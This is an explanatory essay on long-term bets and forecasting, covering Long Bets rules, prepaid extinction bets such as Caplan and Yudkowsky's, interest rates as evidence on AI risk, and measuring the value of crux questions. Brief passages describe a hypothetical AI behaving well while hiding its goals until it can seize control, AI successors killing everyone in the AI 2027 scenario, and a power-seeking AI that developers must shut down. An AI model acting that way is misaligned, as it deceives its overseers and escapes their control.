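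Buffett's argument was about fees, which cost hedge-fund investors about 2.5% a year before the managers took their share of the profits. If avoiding those fees was the index fund's only advantage, and the gap between the two returns varied by 12% a year, Buffett had a 58% chance of leading after one year and 75% after ten. Ted Seides of Protégé, who had given his own side an 85% chance, blamed his loss on an unusually good decade for the index. He may be partly right, since Buffett's margin was about twice the fixed fees.

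### What waiting costs

At 3% inflation, $1,000 kept in cash for ten years will buy what $744 buys today, and it earns nothing in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that someone who wins a 50–50 bet after a century has made 100%, while the same money in shares might have returned 10,000%.

Long Bets, the site that registered Kapor and Kurzweil's wager on the Turing test, reduces this cost by investing the stakes. Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, proposed it in 2001 after two acquaintances nearly bet on when electric cars would become normal. The main rules of Long Bets are:

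- A prediction must run for at least two years and matter to society or science. There is no maximum length.
- The predictor pays $50 to publish it and must explain the reasoning behind it. A challenger must supply a counterargument.
- Each side pays at least $200 when the bet begins, and the odds are always even. The minimum was $1,000 at the launch in 2002, as Finney (2002), in *Long Bets Foundation*, noted at the time.
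- The stakes count as donations to the Long Now Foundation, which invests them and keeps half of the growth. The winner's chosen charity receives everything else.
- If the winner is dead and the chosen charity has closed, the foundation picks a similar one.

Paying a charity gets round American gambling laws, but it also means that nobody can get rich by being right.

The foundation's share of the growth makes long bets expensive. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* gives an example in which two people stake $1,000 each for ten years while investments grow by 7% a year. The winner's charity receives about $2,967. If a bettor invested $1,000 for the same charity instead, it would receive $1,967. Someone who places no value on the opponent's charity therefore needs a 1,967 / 2,967, or 66%, chance of winning to break even, instead of the usual 50%. If one dollar grows to *G* dollars, the break-even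 probability is *G* / (1 + *G*). At 7% growth, it is 53% for a two-year bet and 88% for a thirty-year one.

Two people who give an event a 60% and a 40% chance could therefore both expect to gain from a two-year Long Bet, but not from a ten-year one. Even odds also rule out bets on many other disagreements, such as when one person gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and another gives it 1%. *Long Term Bets* puts the foundation's fee at 41% of the final value over thirty years, assuming 2% inflation and a 4% real return. In exchange, the bettors get someone to review their terms and settle disputes, which is most useful when they don't trust each other.

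Buffett and Protégé chose their own investments. Each side put about $320,000 into government bonds that would grow to $500,000 by the end of the bet. According to The 7 Circles' *Warren Buffett's Annual Letters*, interest rates then fell so far that by 2012 the bonds had reached 96% of their final value and would earn only 0.9% a year from then on. The two sides switched to shares in Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. *Warren Buffett Just Won a $1 Million Bet* (Price, 2017) valued the shares at $2.22 million. Buffett's charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha, received $2.2 million, so the foundation doesn't seem to have taken its usual half of the growth.

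Few Long Bets have produced results. Burns counted nine completed bets by October 2013, more than eleven years after the launch, and two were his own. The site's numbering had passed 700 by 2018, but it includes predictions that nobody challenged. When the Long Now Foundation reviewed 12 entries about the year 2020, only three were bets. In one, which had run for 18 years, the science writer John Horgan beat the physicist Michio Kaku because nobody had received a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics. Kaku was still optimistic about finding evidence for such a theory.

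### Death and default

Matthew Simmons, a banker, bet that oil would average more than $200 a barrel in 2010, but he died that August at 67, before the bet was settled. His opponent John Tierney told the story in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010). Oil rose from about $65 in August 2005 to $145 in the summer of 2008, then fell below $50 in the recession. Asked at the end of 2008 whether he had second thoughts, Simmons replied, "God, no," and called 2010 "an eternity from now". In December 2010, the colleagues handling his affairs checked the prices and declared that his $5,000 should go to Tierney and Rita Simon.

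Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* (2005) complained that $5,000 might mean little to Simmons, and that anyone who believed his forecast could bet many millions on it in the markets. The small stake was poor evidence of his confidence, but it probably made the debt easier to pay after his death.

Annan's opponents were alive but did not pay. He had assumed that the scientists' reputations would be enough to ensure payment, according to Layzej in *climate modeller wins $10,000 wager against Solar physicists*. RealClimate (2021) reported that the physicists had neither paid nor answered an email in the two years after he won, and there is no public sign that they have paid since. According to the same page, Joe Romm, who had bet that Arctic sea ice would disappear early, had not yet paid either, so the problem is not confined to people who doubt climate science.

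Other losers did pay without an escrow. The economist Chris Hope challenged an audience of sceptics to bet £1,000 that 2015 would not be hotter than 2008, and two of them, Ian Plimer and Alan Rudge, accepted. Nuccitelli (2016), in *An Economist & A Climate Scientist Cashed In*, quotes Hope as saying he ended up £1,334 richer after sharing the bet with Annan as a hedge.

Steven Austad and Jay Olshansky made a 150-year bet, so they had to plan for it to be settled after their deaths. Austad, a biologist, thinks someone alive in 2000 will reach 150. Olshansky, who studies patterns in death rates, thinks this is practically impossible. According to The Herald, they signed a contract on 15 September 2000 and each put $150 into an investment fund, then doubled the total to $600 in 2016. Austad wins if anyone born in or before 2000 has lived to 150 by 2150. According to Mainebiz, that person must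 also be cognitively intact, and the money will go to one of the winner's descendants or to a designated university.

In Aventine's *The Billion-Dollar Bet*, Olshansky predicts that the fund will be worth at least $1 billion. That would require growth of about 10% a year for 150 years; at 5%, the fund would reach only about $660,000. If inflation averaged 3%, even $1 billion would be worth just $12 million in year-2000 dollars. The bettors' heirs have good reason to care about the outcome, but nobody can say how much the fund will be worth.

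### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow, in which a third party holds both stakes | Refusal to pay | The money is locked up, and the third party may not last |
| Indexing the payment to inflation or an investment | Loss of value | The loser can still default, perhaps on a much larger debt |
| Naming heirs or institutions as parties | Death | Heirs may lose interest, and institutions may close |
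| Settling as soon as the event occurs | Unnecessary waiting | The person who bet against the event usually has to wait until the deadline |
| Agreeing on interim milestones | Years without a result | Early results may be mostly luck |

Escrow would have solved Annan's problem, but it only helps in a very long bet if the holder survives until the bet resolves. Keith and Haughey (2011) made a $1,000 Long Bet on whether the web page recording their bet would still be available at its original address eleven years later. It was, so Haughey won. This is reassuring for someone planning a ten-year bet, but it is little evidence that an escrow holder will survive until 2150.

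Early settlement usually helps only the person who predicted that something would happen, though Marcus Abramovitch, who asked for early payment in the AI crash bet, was an exception. This pattern can mislead observers. If a hundred people bet that dramatic changes will happen within ten years, they will win most of the bets that settle in the first few years, even if most of them eventually lose.

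Milestones can be just as misleading. For its price to triple steadily by 2010, oil had to cost about $128 by the summer of 2008, in 2005 dollars. It peaked at about $130, so Simmons seemed to be on schedule, but a few months later the price was below its starting point. A milestone that summer would have favored Simmons, who lost the bet, while one half a year later would have favored his opponent.

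The longevity bet needs milestones more than most, but the bettors would have to agree on what each milestone would mean. Someone who lived to 124 would break the record of 122 years that Jeanne Calment set in 1997, but would barely change the case against Austad. Olshansky says that the yearly risk of death is close to 50% after the age of 100. At that rate, a person of 122 has about a one in 268 million chance of reaching 150. A treatment that greatly reduced the death rate among the very old would change the case a lot.

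Olshansky also predicted in 1990 that life expectancy would rise more slowly, and he says thirty years of data have proved him right. Austad agrees that progress has slowed and concludes that researchers should treat ageing itself instead of fighting cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's one at a time. Both men can therefore accept the same interim result and keep their original positions.

### Short bets and late answers

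Anyone deciding whether to fund research on ageing needs an answer long before 2150. Austad cannot win before the late 2050s, because the oldest people alive today were born around 1909 and would not turn 150 until then. A ten-year bet on whether someone will break Calment's longevity record would settle much sooner, but one unusually healthy person could decide it without any advance in medicine.

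The bet on explosive economic growth has the same difficulty on a shorter timescale. If the fast-growth side wins in 2033, governments will learn only after a 15% boom that they should have prepared for it. Moll and MacAskill could bet on growth in 2027 instead and have a result early in 2028. But both might expect an ordinary year, and then neither would learn much if growth turned out to be ordinary.

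## Bets on a catastrophe that would stop the winner collecting

Moll and MacAskill can settle their bet whether or not the economy booms, but someone who bets on human extinction can never collect, because they lose if humanity survives and nobody is left to pay them if it doesn't. Even at odds of a thousand to one, someone who was 99% sure of extinction should refuse an ordinary bet on it, so nobody could infer their beliefs from the refusal.

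### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution is a *prepaid bet*, in which the optimist pays at the start and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the catastrophe does not happen. Kokotajlo's bet on AGI works this way. The best-known prepaid bet on extinction is between Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan published the terms in 2017 in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

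Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which are unusually easy to apply. Caplan wins if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". He would win even if AI had killed all but a few thousand people, although most definitions of existential catastrophe would cover that. He would also win if someone in control of an AI had deliberately used it to end the world. Philosophical arguments that we live in a simulation don't count. If either man dies, his heirs take over his side, though Yudkowsky's main heir owes nothing unless they inherited more than $200.

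Financially, this is a loan that Yudkowsky need not repay if the world ends. Doubling a sum over 13 years takes interest of about 5.5% a year, here on top of inflation. Let *r* be the highest real (inflation-adjusted) rate Yudkowsky would pay on a loan if he were certain to survive. Then $100 in 2017 is worth as much to him as $100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ in 2030. If he gives doom a probability *p*, he expects to repay $200 × (1 − *p*), so the bet is worth accepting when

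*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

If *r* is 2%, Yudkowsky should accept only if he thinks the chance of doom is above about 35%. If *r* is 5%, the threshold is about 6%. If *r* is above 5.5%, he should accept even if he thinks doom is impossible. An observer who doesn't know how much Yudkowsky wanted the money in 2017 can't tell which threshold applied to him.

Caplan's side of the bet is even less informative. He loses his $100 if the world ends, but he would also have lost it in a savings account. For someone who is saving the money anyway and trusts the borrower, the bet is better than any investment that earns less than 5.5% after inflation, however likely extinction is. Even a saver who thought extinction was 50% likely could sensibly have taken his side. Caplan recognised this and called the bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He would have offered the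 same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

Yudkowsky also had a motive unrelated to the money. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky asked him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to save the world.

### Colbourn's bets and the case for a bank loan

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has made two similar bets over much shorter periods. The first was in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who sent €10,000 to PauseAI (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses in January 2028.

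Colbourn had said that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. He gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million.

The second bet was with Caplan, who announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he had paid Colbourn $250 and would receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 1 January 2030. He thought this was a much better deal than his first bet because he would double his money in under four years.

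| Bet | Paid at the start | Due if people survive | Length | Real interest per year | Lowest *p* worth accepting if *r* is 2% | If *r* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 years | about 19% or more | about 46% | about 40% |

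The shorter bets measure a pessimist's belief better, because ordinary differences in *r* have little time to compound. But these thresholds come from comparing the bet with doing nothing, and Colbourn might have been able to borrow elsewhere. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Grilo's post, argued that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing the €10,000, giving it to PauseAI and repaying about €15,000 after four years. A bank can't collect after extinction either, so if a cheaper loan is available, it is a better choice financially than the bet, however likely Colbourn thinks extinction is.

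Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because his income was small and irregular, even though he had substantial assets. He could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the rate might rise above 15%, and a fall in the price of his collateral could force him to sell. This reply is only partly convincing, because even at 15% he would have owed about €16,700 at the end of 2027, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet.

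He also said that a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028, because it might help to prevent the catastrophe. That is a good reason to raise money quickly, but he could have done that with a loan. And he expected his risky investments to more than double if the world survived. If he was right, the bet would be worth accepting even for someone who thought extinction impossible.

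Colbourn most likely chose a bet for the publicity. He wanted to show how seriously he took the danger, and he doubted that a smaller sum would have the same effect. He had hoped to bet with "enemies, not friends", ideally an effective accelerationist, who would want AI to develop as fast as possible. One commenter objected that when people accept financially bad bets for the attention, all bets become less reliable as evidence of belief. The objection is fair, though Colbourn was at least open about his reasons.

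Default is a greater problem here than in most bets. A commenter pointed out that someone who thinks the world is nearly doomed has a reason to spend even the money needed for repayment, on pleasure or on trying to prevent the disaster. Escrow would protect the optimist but defeat the purpose of the bet, since Colbourn would have to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000. He considered using his house as security, but heard that a court probably would not enforce the contract.

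Grilo therefore relied on Colbourn's reputation. Assuming that shares would otherwise have earned him 5% a year after inflation, he needed to receive at least 60% of the repayment to come out ahead, and he expected about 90%. He had considered that Colbourn might keep the money to fight AI risk, but thought Colbourn would be no more desperate at the end of 2027 than in 2024, because the world would look about as risky.

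Caplan argued from the logic of these loans that people who took their own pessimism seriously would obviously borrow heavily to enjoy the last few years, and he said he had never met an "AI doomer" who was doing so. But someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction must also plan for a 50% chance of having to repay the debts, and lenders limit how much anyone can borrow. Many pessimists would also rather spend money on preventing a catastrophe than on enjoying themselves. Colbourn rejected the idea even for someone who was 90% sure of doom, because he blamed the same short-term thinking for creating the danger. Caplan's argument is stronger against people who say that everyone will almost certainly be dead within a few years but still pay into a pension.

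### What interest rates reveal

If millions of savers expected doom and acted on it even a little, interest rates should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of explosive growth should have the same effect. People who expect to be dead or much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract their savings.

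A standard formula, named after the same Frank Ramsey who measured belief with bets, makes this more precise. In a simple version,

real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, the rate would be about 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction were 10%, it would be about 13%.

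Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth may raise them while the risk of extinction lowers them. Basil Halperin made this point in a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. He said the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was then 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but within the historical range. He thought it would be far higher if investors expected 30% growth within the next few decades. In the forum post that began the debate, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

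The argument works much better against extreme forecasts than against moderate ones. A bond is useful to its owner only if people are alive when it matures, so a buyer who gives extinction a probability *p* should want 1 / (1 − *p*) times the usual repayment. Marcus Williams's 70% chance of extinction within three years, which assumes that society does not respond, would add about 49 percentage points to the yearly return on a three-year bond. Investors clearly don't expect anything like that. But Evan Hubinger's figure of just over 10% within ten years would add only about 1.1 points to the yearly return on a ten-year bond. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the yield on 2 December, but nobody can tell from it whether investors are getting an extra point for extinction.

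Real rates have risen in 2026, but government and corporate borrowing could explain the rise. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that the 30-year real yield was around 3%, close to an 18-year high. Large technology companies had already issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues from data on American saving and investment that the deficit is overwhelmingly to blame. Halperin thinks the companies' borrowing probably matters too. That borrowing shows that the companies expect data centres to be profitable, but not that anyone expects explosive growth or extinction.

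Some economists also doubt the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". The formula assumes that extra money will be less useful in a richer future, but if AI mainly produced new medicines that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In models of this kind, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to consume less, so they want more bonds, which lowers the interest rate. If Maresca is right, low rates are poor evidence against an AI boom. They would still be some evidence against imminent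 extinction, since people who expect to die soon have little use for safe bonds.

The best evidence on how markets react to AI news also contradicts the simple theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around the dates of 30 major model releases by leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

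To check whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, and 13% of the time with a window of 30 days on either side. The pattern is suggestive but not overwhelming.

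According to a simple version of the Ramsey formula, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Both seem odd reactions to news that AI is progressing faster. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that investors are becoming pessimistic about growth. They suggest instead that AI progress improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi consider both this explanation and Maresca's possible, and say they can't tell from their data which is right.

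*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep on their own servers but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. So even if investors are thinking hard about AI, the direction of interest rate moves does not show what they expect from it.

Markets have one advantage over Yudkowsky's bet. A trader who expects doom can bet that bond prices will fall, and profit if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. But if they don't become frightened until the last few days, the trade never pays, and prices may give no warning.

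### Betting on what would come first

A pessimist can also bet on an event that would precede or accompany a catastrophe but leave people alive to pay. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects AI will transform the world economy but is unsure whether the result will be wonderful or terrible. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half that level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

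The odds imply a 17% chance of one extreme or the other. To quadruple in 20 years, output must grow by about 7.2% a year. At a more usual 3%, it would be only 1.8 times as large. Explosive growth could start quite late and still count. If growth were normal until the middle of 2041, about three and a half years at 30% would be enough. Halving world output would take a disaster far worse than the COVID-19 recession, which reduced it by about 3%. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period.

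Caplan decides whether it is "plausible" that output crossed either threshold, whereas the 2026 bet on US growth is tied to an official statistic. He has promised to count production that the statistics miss, such as AI systems building huge amounts in outer space for their own purposes. Karnofsky could therefore win if AI escaped human control without hurting anyone. Caplan is judging his own bet, and a reader joked that output would reach 3.99 times its 2024 level, a reference to Caplan's narrow win over Mark Steyn in a bet about the European Union.

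Combining the two extremes lets Karnofsky bet that AI will have dramatic effects without deciding whether they will be good, but a win would not show which extreme he should have expected. Karnofsky would collect nothing if humanity went extinct, because the stakes become void if either man dies before the bet resolves. Extinction would also kill the three backup judges Caplan named to declare an official winner in that case.

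Money would also be worth less to Karnofsky after a boom. Suppose his income grows in line with world output and every doubling of it is worth the same to him. If he could win only through a boom, he would need to think one about 31% likely, instead of 17%, for the bet to be worth accepting. Money would be worth more to him after a collapse, as long as Caplan could still pay.

Pessimists sometimes doubt that any such bet can help, because both sides may predict the same events until shortly before the catastrophe. An AI that wanted control would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take it. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano ran into this difficulty when they looked for near-term events on which their forecasts differed.

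One way to test the idea is to look at what a detailed extinction scenario predicts before the end. Kokotajlo helped write one, *AI 2027*, which Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* summarises. In it, AI agents fully automate coding and AI research by 2027 and create smarter and smarter successors. In one ending, the successors kill everyone by the middle of 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since revised the dates, but the order of events is what matters here. The world changes enormously about three years before the end, although much of the change could happen inside a few companies, where outsiders might not see it.

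Caplan's comparison with electricity implies that such rapid automation is very unlikely, so he and Kokotajlo disagree about something they could observe well before any extinction. Some evidence has already appeared. When Caplan announced his second bet in 2026, he acknowledged that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people had expected, and that pessimists should therefore think his defeat more foreseeable, but he still scoffed at the idea of extinction.

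But someone may expect AI to automate research as soon as Kokotajlo does, yet expect people to keep control of it. The two might predict nearly the same events until an AI turns on people or clearly could have and did not. So the claim that the world would look the same may be right about disputes over an AI's goals, particularly if the AI can hide them, though it is mostly wrong about disputes over speed. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a pessimist who bet that AI research would be automated would have about three years to collect and spend the winnings, but an optimist who expected fast, controllable AI would have no reason to take the other side.

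## What a crux is and how its value is measured

A question is a *crux* for a person if its answer would change their view of a larger question. A bet on whether AI will automate its own research would tell two people something about extinction only if that question were a crux for at least one of them. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Duncan Sabien, who in 2017 described "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for a question that would change both their minds.

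### Cruxes and mere disagreements

People can disagree strongly about a question that is a crux for neither of them. *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public archive of forecasts, gives a simple case. A sceptic with the alias Eve puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Eve also sees a 15% chance that, before 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks will rely on AI and a security breach will kill or injure at least 100 people. But Eve would put the risk of extinction at 3% whether or not this happened.

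Suppose an opponent gives the attacks an 80% chance and would also learn nothing about extinction from them. The two could easily agree on a bet about cyberattacks that both expect to gain from, but the result would not change their disagreement about extinction.

A question can also be a crux for two people who have nothing to bet on because they assign it the same probability. For example, both may think that there is a 10% chance of an AI accident that kills a million people, and that such an accident would make them much more worried about extinction.

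For a pair of people, the important thing is the distance between their estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls a question a convergent crux if its answer should, on average, narrow that distance, and a divergent crux if it should widen it.

### Value of information

Let *U* be the larger question, such as whether AI causes extinction by 2100, and let *c* be a possible crux. To measure how much *c* matters to someone, you need four of their probabilities: *P*(*U*), *P*(*c*), the probability of *U* if the answer to *c* is yes, and the probability of *U* if it is no. A survey has to ask for only three of these, because a consistent person's two conditional estimates must average back to the current one:

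*P*(*U*) = *P*(*c*) × *P*(*U* if yes) + (1 − *P*(*c*)) × *P*(*U* if no).

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure the size of a change of mind with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If someone's probability moves from *p* to *p*′, the divergence is

KL = *p*′ log₂(*p*′ / *p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*)).

It is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as the new estimate moves away from the old one. With logarithms in base 2, the unit is the bit. The *value of information* (VOI) is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

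VOI = *P*(*c*) × KL if yes + (1 − *P*(*c*)) × KL if no.

VOI is how much a person expects to learn about the larger question by finding out the answer to the smaller one. Apart from the change of units, it also equals the improvement they expect in their logarithmic score on the larger question.

VOI is highest when a crux reveals the answer to *U* itself. This maximum equals the *entropy* of the person's original estimate, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which measures how uncertain they are. Entropy is one bit at a probability of 50% and falls towards zero as the person becomes certain either way. Dividing VOI by the entropy gives the *percentage of maximum value of information* (POM VOI). A crux with a POM VOI of 100% would settle *U*, while one with 0%, like the cyberattacks for Eve, would not change the person's estimate.

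Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a person who puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of an event that would be very good news.

| Answer | Chance | New estimate of the risk | Divergence from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.178 bits |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 0.008 bits |

The VOI is 0.20 × 0.178 + 0.80 × 0.008, or about 0.042 bits. An oracle's answer would be worth 0.811 bits, the entropy at 25%, so the POM VOI is 0.042 / 0.811, or about 5%. The value is low even though a "yes" would cut this person's estimate by three quarters, mainly because the answer will probably be "no", which would move the estimate by less than five percentage points.

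Their second example is a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and whose crux also has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.37% and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. The VOI is 0.008 bits, less than a fifth of the first person's, but the POM VOI is higher than the first person's, at about 9%. McCaslin and colleagues prefer the percentage because someone who is already nearly sure has little left to learn, so almost every question would look worthless to them on the raw measure.

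VOI also corrects a weakness in the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favours one theory over another. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the objection that such ratios ignore how likely the event is to happen. An event that would favour Yampolskiy over LeCun by a thousand to one is a poor subject for a bet if both men give it at most a one-in-a-million chance of happening by the deadline.

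### When a crux widens a disagreement

*Value of discrimination* (VOD) applies the same idea to two people. McCaslin and colleagues measure their current disagreement by how much each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. One way to write this is to add the divergence from *a* to *b* to the divergence from *b* to *a*, where *a* and *b* are the two estimates of *U*. The next step is to calculate the same quantity for their estimates after a "yes" and after a "no", and average the two results. The two people may disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the average uses a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds. Then

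VOD = current disagreement − average disagreement after the answer.

A positive VOD means the pair should end up closer on average. Dividing the VOD by their current disagreement gives the share of that disagreement the crux should remove.

These invented numbers show a question that works well and one that backfires:

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
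| Convergent crux: pessimist | 80% | 20% | 24% | 4% |
| Convergent crux: optimist | 5% | 1% | 15% | 0.26% |
| Divergent crux: pessimist | 50% | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| Divergent crux: optimist | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The convergent crux should remove about 86% of the disagreement. The pair are 19 percentage points apart now, and would be 9 points apart after a "yes" and about 4 after a "no". The divergent crux should increase the disagreement by about 16%. The gap would either grow to 34 points or shrink to 4. The average gap would still be 19 points, but the measured disagreement would rise because KL divergence gives extra weight to large gaps.

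The second case illustrates a general rule. If two consistent people give a crux the same probability, each person's conditional estimates average to their current estimate, so the gap between the two people also averages to the current gap. The VOD then can't be positive, however much the answer would move them both. A crux can be expected to shrink a disagreement only if the two people disagree about how likely the crux is, which they also need to do to bet on it. But they can disagree about its probability without the crux being expected to shrink their disagreement, as in the example of Eve's cyberattacks.

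A crux can also push two people in opposite directions. McCaslin and colleagues asked sceptical superforecasters and experts worried about AI how their estimates of the risk of extinction would change if, by 2070, no AI system were both highly capable across many fields and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. On average, the experts would raise their estimates by about half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. The superforecasters may have thought that a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all.

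The convergent crux in the table is unrealistically good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* points out that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two people would probably disagree less already.

### Finding cruxes with conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues developed a method based on *conditional trees* to find out whether experts could produce better questions than those popular on forecasting sites. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events, with a branch for each outcome and a new estimate for the larger question at the end of every path.

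They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each interview took about an hour and went roughly as follows:

1. The interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Extinction here meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.
2. They brainstormed events that might happen by an early date, usually 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would greatly raise their estimate. If the estimate was already very high, the interviewer sometimes asked for events that would lower it.
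3. They chose the best event or combination of events, added detail, and gave a new estimate of extinction on the assumption that it had happened.
4. They repeated the exercise for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070, assuming that the earlier events had already occurred.

Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their questions was among the most valuable. A separate team then turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. One idea was that AI systems might start to exclude people from ordinary life. In the finished question, this counts as happening if, for example, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

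Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. Thirteen of the questions then received assessments of around 20 minutes. Most of these were chosen because they had done well in the quick round or with stand-ins for the experts. For comparison, the superforecasters also assessed ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site. Eleven experts assessed smaller random selections of questions. The superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 an average probability of 0.25%, and the experts gave it 17%.

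| Question | Latest date | POM VOI, superforecasters | POM VOI, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the response has not reduced the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
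| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| A computer passes the Turing test in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

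Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The interviews produced some good cruxes, but someone still had to select them, so the comparison makes the method look a little better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues had already filtered the interview questions for informativeness, whereas they chose the popular questions for their popularity. As a check, they also included two interview questions drawn at random from the lower half of the quick ratings. One of these, about AI systems buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year, scored only 0.02% with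 the superforecasters, worse than most of the popular questions.

Even good crux questions resolve only a little of the uncertainty. The interview questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the comparison questions, but on average each would resolve only about 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

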